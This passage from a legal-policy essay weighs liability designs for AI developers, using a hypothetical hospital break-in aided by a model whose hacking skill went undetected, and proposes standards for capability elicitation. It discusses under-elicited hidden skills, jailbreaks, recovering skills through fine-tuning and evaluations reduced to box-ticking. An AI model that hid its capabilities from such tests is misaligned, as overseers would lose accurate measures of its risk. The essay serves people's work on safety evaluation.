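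Congress might override state laws like these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and displace state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes an earlier bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Another House draft would instead make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

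### A presumption that documented testing rebuts

The first design limits the presumption to kinds of capability on a published list, such as skill at cyberattacks. If a model causes harm through a listed kind of capability, the court presumes that the developer knew of it. The developer can rebut the presumption with records showing that it tested for that kind of capability to a stated standard. Capabilities that nobody would think to test for stay off the list.

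None of these laws and bills contains this rule. Quebec's sales law comes close but has no written testing standard. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced almost the opposite rule in Illinois in February 2026 as SB 3590. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would presume that a product is not defective if the company has documented its testing in line with industry best practices, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company must also have reduced foreseeable risks, disclosed them and published a data sheet that includes red-teaming results.

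SB 3590 requires the injured person to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and good paperwork by the developer makes this harder to prove. The design described here initially places the burden on the developer instead, and good testing removes it. SB 3590 is also confusingly drafted, because one subsection grants the presumption "if and only if" the company meets the testing conditions, and the next grants the same presumption "if and only if" it has a risk management policy.

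This design leaves victims without compensation when a diligent developer misses a capability, and they might object to that. Negligence law has the same limit, and the presumption is meant to stop developers from profiting by not looking for capabilities. If a legislature wants every victim to be compensated, strict liability or compulsory insurance would do that more directly. Deciding how to write the standard is harder than answering this objection.

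### An inference from missing records

Under the second design, the developer must keep its test records, and a court may assume that any records the developer fails to produce were unfavorable to it. The Future of Life Institute's bill contains such a rule. Directive 2024/2853 goes further by requiring a court to presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose.

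The bill requires records "sufficient to establish" that the developer carried out reasonable testing. A developer that never tested can't have such records, so a court could draw the inference against it too, even though it has no test results to lose or hide.

The more serious difficulty is that a developer could keep perfect records of a bad test. Marlow has all its logs, so the court would have nothing to infer. But the logs show that it used one plain instruction, one attempt per task and no tools, which is the evidence the hospital needs to prove carelessness. The rule works by getting the evidence into court, which was the best reason for presuming knowledge, and it does so without requiring a false finding about what anyone knew.

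The rule fits downloadable models less well. Their developer has test records but no logs of what people did with the copies, and someone may cause harm with an old copy after the six-year period ends. A legislature could extend the period until some years after the developer stops offering the model, but that would still not cover a copy that someone keeps for a decade.

### Strict liability

The third design makes developers pay for harm from a defective model, regardless of what they knew or how careful they were. The AI LEAD Act contains this rule alongside its rules on carelessness. It would make a developer liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people who use or misuse the product in a foreseeable way, even if the developer had taken all possible care. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil has worked with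 legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would put more liability on developers.

Under this design, the parties would no longer need to argue about what the developer knew. The hospital would still have to persuade a court that the model was defective because of its skill at break-ins or the lack of a safeguard around that skill.

Ramakrishnan makes the strongest objection, which is that a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withhold useful models or make them worse. Insurance for unknown risks may also be hard to buy. Supporters can point to nuclear power, where American law makes companies pay regardless of fault. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the Price-Anderson Act created insurance pools that the large nuclear companies fund jointly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the pools paid about $71 million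 in claims and legal costs.

The comparison only partly answers the objection. Even Weil points out that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such agreement about AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggests requiring AI companies to carry insurance anyway, because insurers would then have a reason to work out the risks.

### Duties after release

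The fourth design requires a developer whose model is in use to watch for new capabilities and jailbreaks, warn people who can act on the warning, and fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American law already contains much of this. The 1998 Restatement supports a duty to warn after the sale if the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that a product poses a substantial risk. In Sharkey's view, testing a model before release doesn't allow developers to ignore what users find later.

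Sharkey mainly compares AI to medicines. A drug company runs trials before approval, but new side effects almost always appear once a larger and more varied population takes the drug. The company must revise the label when there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. The US Supreme Court has noted that the regulator alone can't monitor all 11,000 drugs on the market, and that lawsuits uncover hazards and encourage companies to disclose them. An AI model is exposed to a similarly varied population of users, prompts and scaffolds after release.

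Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, Marlow might have to respond to scaffolds that outsiders build. But a court could distinguish the two, because the turbines needed the added parts to work, while Marlow's model works without a scaffold for attacking networks.

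California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within twenty-four hours. The definition covers a few grave events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. It doesn't cover the discovery that a model is much better at hacking than its developer had reported.

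A duty that begins after release comes too late for the first victim, and a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The first problem is less serious when outsiders publish a method before criminals use it, as in Marlow's case, because the developer then has a chance to act. The only good answer to the second is more testing before publication. A developer that releases a model it can't later correct should have to show that it tested with a wider margin for error.

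### Protection for developers that publish

The fifth design protects developers from lawsuits in return for testing and openness. The most prominent attempt in 2026 was Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published and followed a safety protocol, and published a report on the model at release. Critical harms are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. They must result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

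OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444. An OpenAI employee testified that a patchwork of state rules could create friction without making anyone much safer, according to PPC Land. Anthropic opposed the bill and backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for some harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar "very low", because intentional wrongdoing involving AI is very hard to prove.

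A shield that depended on good testing could in principle be sensible, because it would give developers a reason to test, as in the earlier numerical example, where the developer ran a test because the test excused it. SB 3444 requires too little testing for its shield. The protocol need only contain a high-level summary of the developer's testing procedures, and the bill sets no minimum quality for them. A developer could qualify with a protocol that promised one attempt per task with a plain instruction, as long as it kept that promise.

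The bill also waives both publications if the developer does not reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially in capability or risk from one it has already evaluated. Unelicited capabilities are most likely to cause trouble when a developer assumes that a new model is much like the last one. Under the waiver, that developer could keep its protection and publish nothing about the new model.

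Published reports can leave out a great deal. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the losses of control it later admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, after several missed deadlines and no recorded vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Cunningham had already said that the bill's final version was highly unlikely to include sweeping protection. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). It requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo annual audits, which independent third parties must carry out, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*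 (Edinger, 2026).

The RISE Act, a bill also before the U.S. Congress, would give developers conditional immunity for errors their products make. It defines a model card as a public description of a product's training, evaluation and limits that is at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if all the peers test badly, a bad card would meet the definition.

### What an elicitation standard would contain

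Every design except strict liability needs some idea of what counts as adequate testing, and even strict liability would work better if insurers had one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has gone furthest toward defining it. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, according to PPC Land. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

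The code's safety chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, using techniques such as extra computation, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. It says the tests should match what realistic misusers could achieve and how people will probably use the model. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find anyone qualified. These are good principles, but a court deciding whether Marlow had met them would want more detail.

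The standard should first require tests of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for inability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) recommends testing both with and without safeguards, and finds that most companies reported only one or the other. In the paper's own comparison, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry knowledge, scoring 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Both results are needed to show that o1 was less likely to help with a dangerous request even though it knew about as much. The researchers had to use harmless-looking questions as a substitute because they had no access to the models without safeguards. An outside tester under a legal standard should have that access, with strict security.

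The standard should also require fine-tuning on good examples of each dangerous task. This often takes little effort, since Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a hidden skill from a single example in some cases. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights should also try what a downloader would try, including training the model to stop refusing.

A computation budget is harder to fix in advance. METR stopped at 500,000 tokens per task in 2024, and by late 2025 AISI was using limits a hundred times larger. A statute that copied METR's number would have been badly out of date within two years. A budget in money would last longer, because as prices fall, the same sum buys more computation for testers and criminals alike. The standard could require a developer to spend at least what a competent criminal gang might spend on each dangerous skill, and to keep testing if the score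 is still rising when that money runs out. The developer should also report how the score changed with spending.

Outside testers should have enough time to develop their own methods, and the developer should not be free to choose only friendly testers. The audits in Illinois are useful but don't replace such tests, because they examine a company's safety practices once a year, while new models appear every few months.

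Finally, the developer should test again when methods improve, even if the model hasn't changed. A practical rule would require retesting at fixed intervals and soon after anyone publishes a method that greatly raises scores on a comparable model. This duty would last as long as the developer offers the model. If the weights are downloadable, retesting can lead only to a warning, so the standard could require a larger safety margin at release.

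### Who would write it, and how it could decay

Legislators are poorly placed to write detailed testing methods, and judges would see the question only after something had gone wrong. A legislature could instead define the duty in general terms and have a technical body, such as NIST or AISI, publish the methods and revise them, perhaps twice a year. Courts would then decide whether a developer had followed the version in force on the day of release. SB 3590 refers to NIST's existing risk management framework, but that framework is general and doesn't specify how many attempts or tokens to allow.

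Developers would have to help set the tests, since they know most about their models, but they also benefit from easy tests. Their existing commitments give reason for caution. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some commitments have become weaker without a clear explanation. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve companies assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

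This kind of standard can easily become box-ticking. Developers learn to run only the listed tests and treat the minimum budget as the usual one. Testers who depend on repeat business stop looking for unwelcome results. After a few years, developers may have flawless records while outsiders still find dangerous capabilities within weeks.

Under both the Future of Life Institute's bill and the AI LEAD Act, compliance with regulations doesn't by itself defeat a claim. This lets courts reject compliance that exists only on paper, but it makes the standard less attractive to developers, who could meet every requirement and still lose. A compromise would be to let compliance rebut the presumption of knowledge unless the claimant shows that the developer had a specific reason to look further.

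As another safeguard, the technical body could record how far outsiders later exceeded each developer's published results, using the same model and methods that existed at release. If a developer's tests repeatedly fell far short, courts could give its next set of records less weight. Marlow's gap of twenty-seven tasks would then count against it when it released its next model. This safeguard would reward developers for accurate tests and be difficult to satisfy with paperwork, but it would depend on outsiders having access to the model and a reason to publish what they find.

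### Marlow under the five designs

The table compares the original case, in which ordinary testing would have found the skill, with one in which researchers invented the necessary method after release. It assumes that the hospital can prove causation, that its losses count, and that cyberattack skills are on the list of capabilities developers must test for.

| Rule | Ordinary testing would have found the skill | No method then known would have |
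|---|---|---|
| Presumption that documented testing rebuts | The court treats Marlow as having known | The same, unless the rule also accepts proof that no available method would have worked |
| Inference from missing records | No inference, but the records help the hospital prove carelessness | No inference, and the records don't show that better testing would have helped |
| Strict liability | Liable if the model was defective | Liable if the model was defective |
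| Duties after release | Liable if Marlow had time to act on the researchers' findings and didn't | Same |
| Protection on the pattern of SB 3444 | No protection, because the harm is too small | Same |

Under the duties after release, the outcome depends on the dates. If the criminal attacked on the evening the researchers published, no reasonable developer could have stopped him. If he attacked three weeks later and Marlow had done nothing, the hospital would have a strong claim without having to prove what Marlow knew at release. A developer that followed security research and could restrict suspicious accounts within a day would face little risk of liability under this rule.

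The protection in SB 3444 might not cover even a much larger attack. Suppose the criminal used Marlow's model against forty hospitals and a hundred and fifty patients died. The deaths would meet the bill's threshold, but he chose the targets and directed the break-ins, so the attack would not meet the requirement that the model act without meaningful human intervention. If he had only typed a goal and left the rest to the model, Marlow could argue that the requirement was met. The developer's protection would then depend on how little the criminal did, and a more capable model would make that protection easier to obtain.
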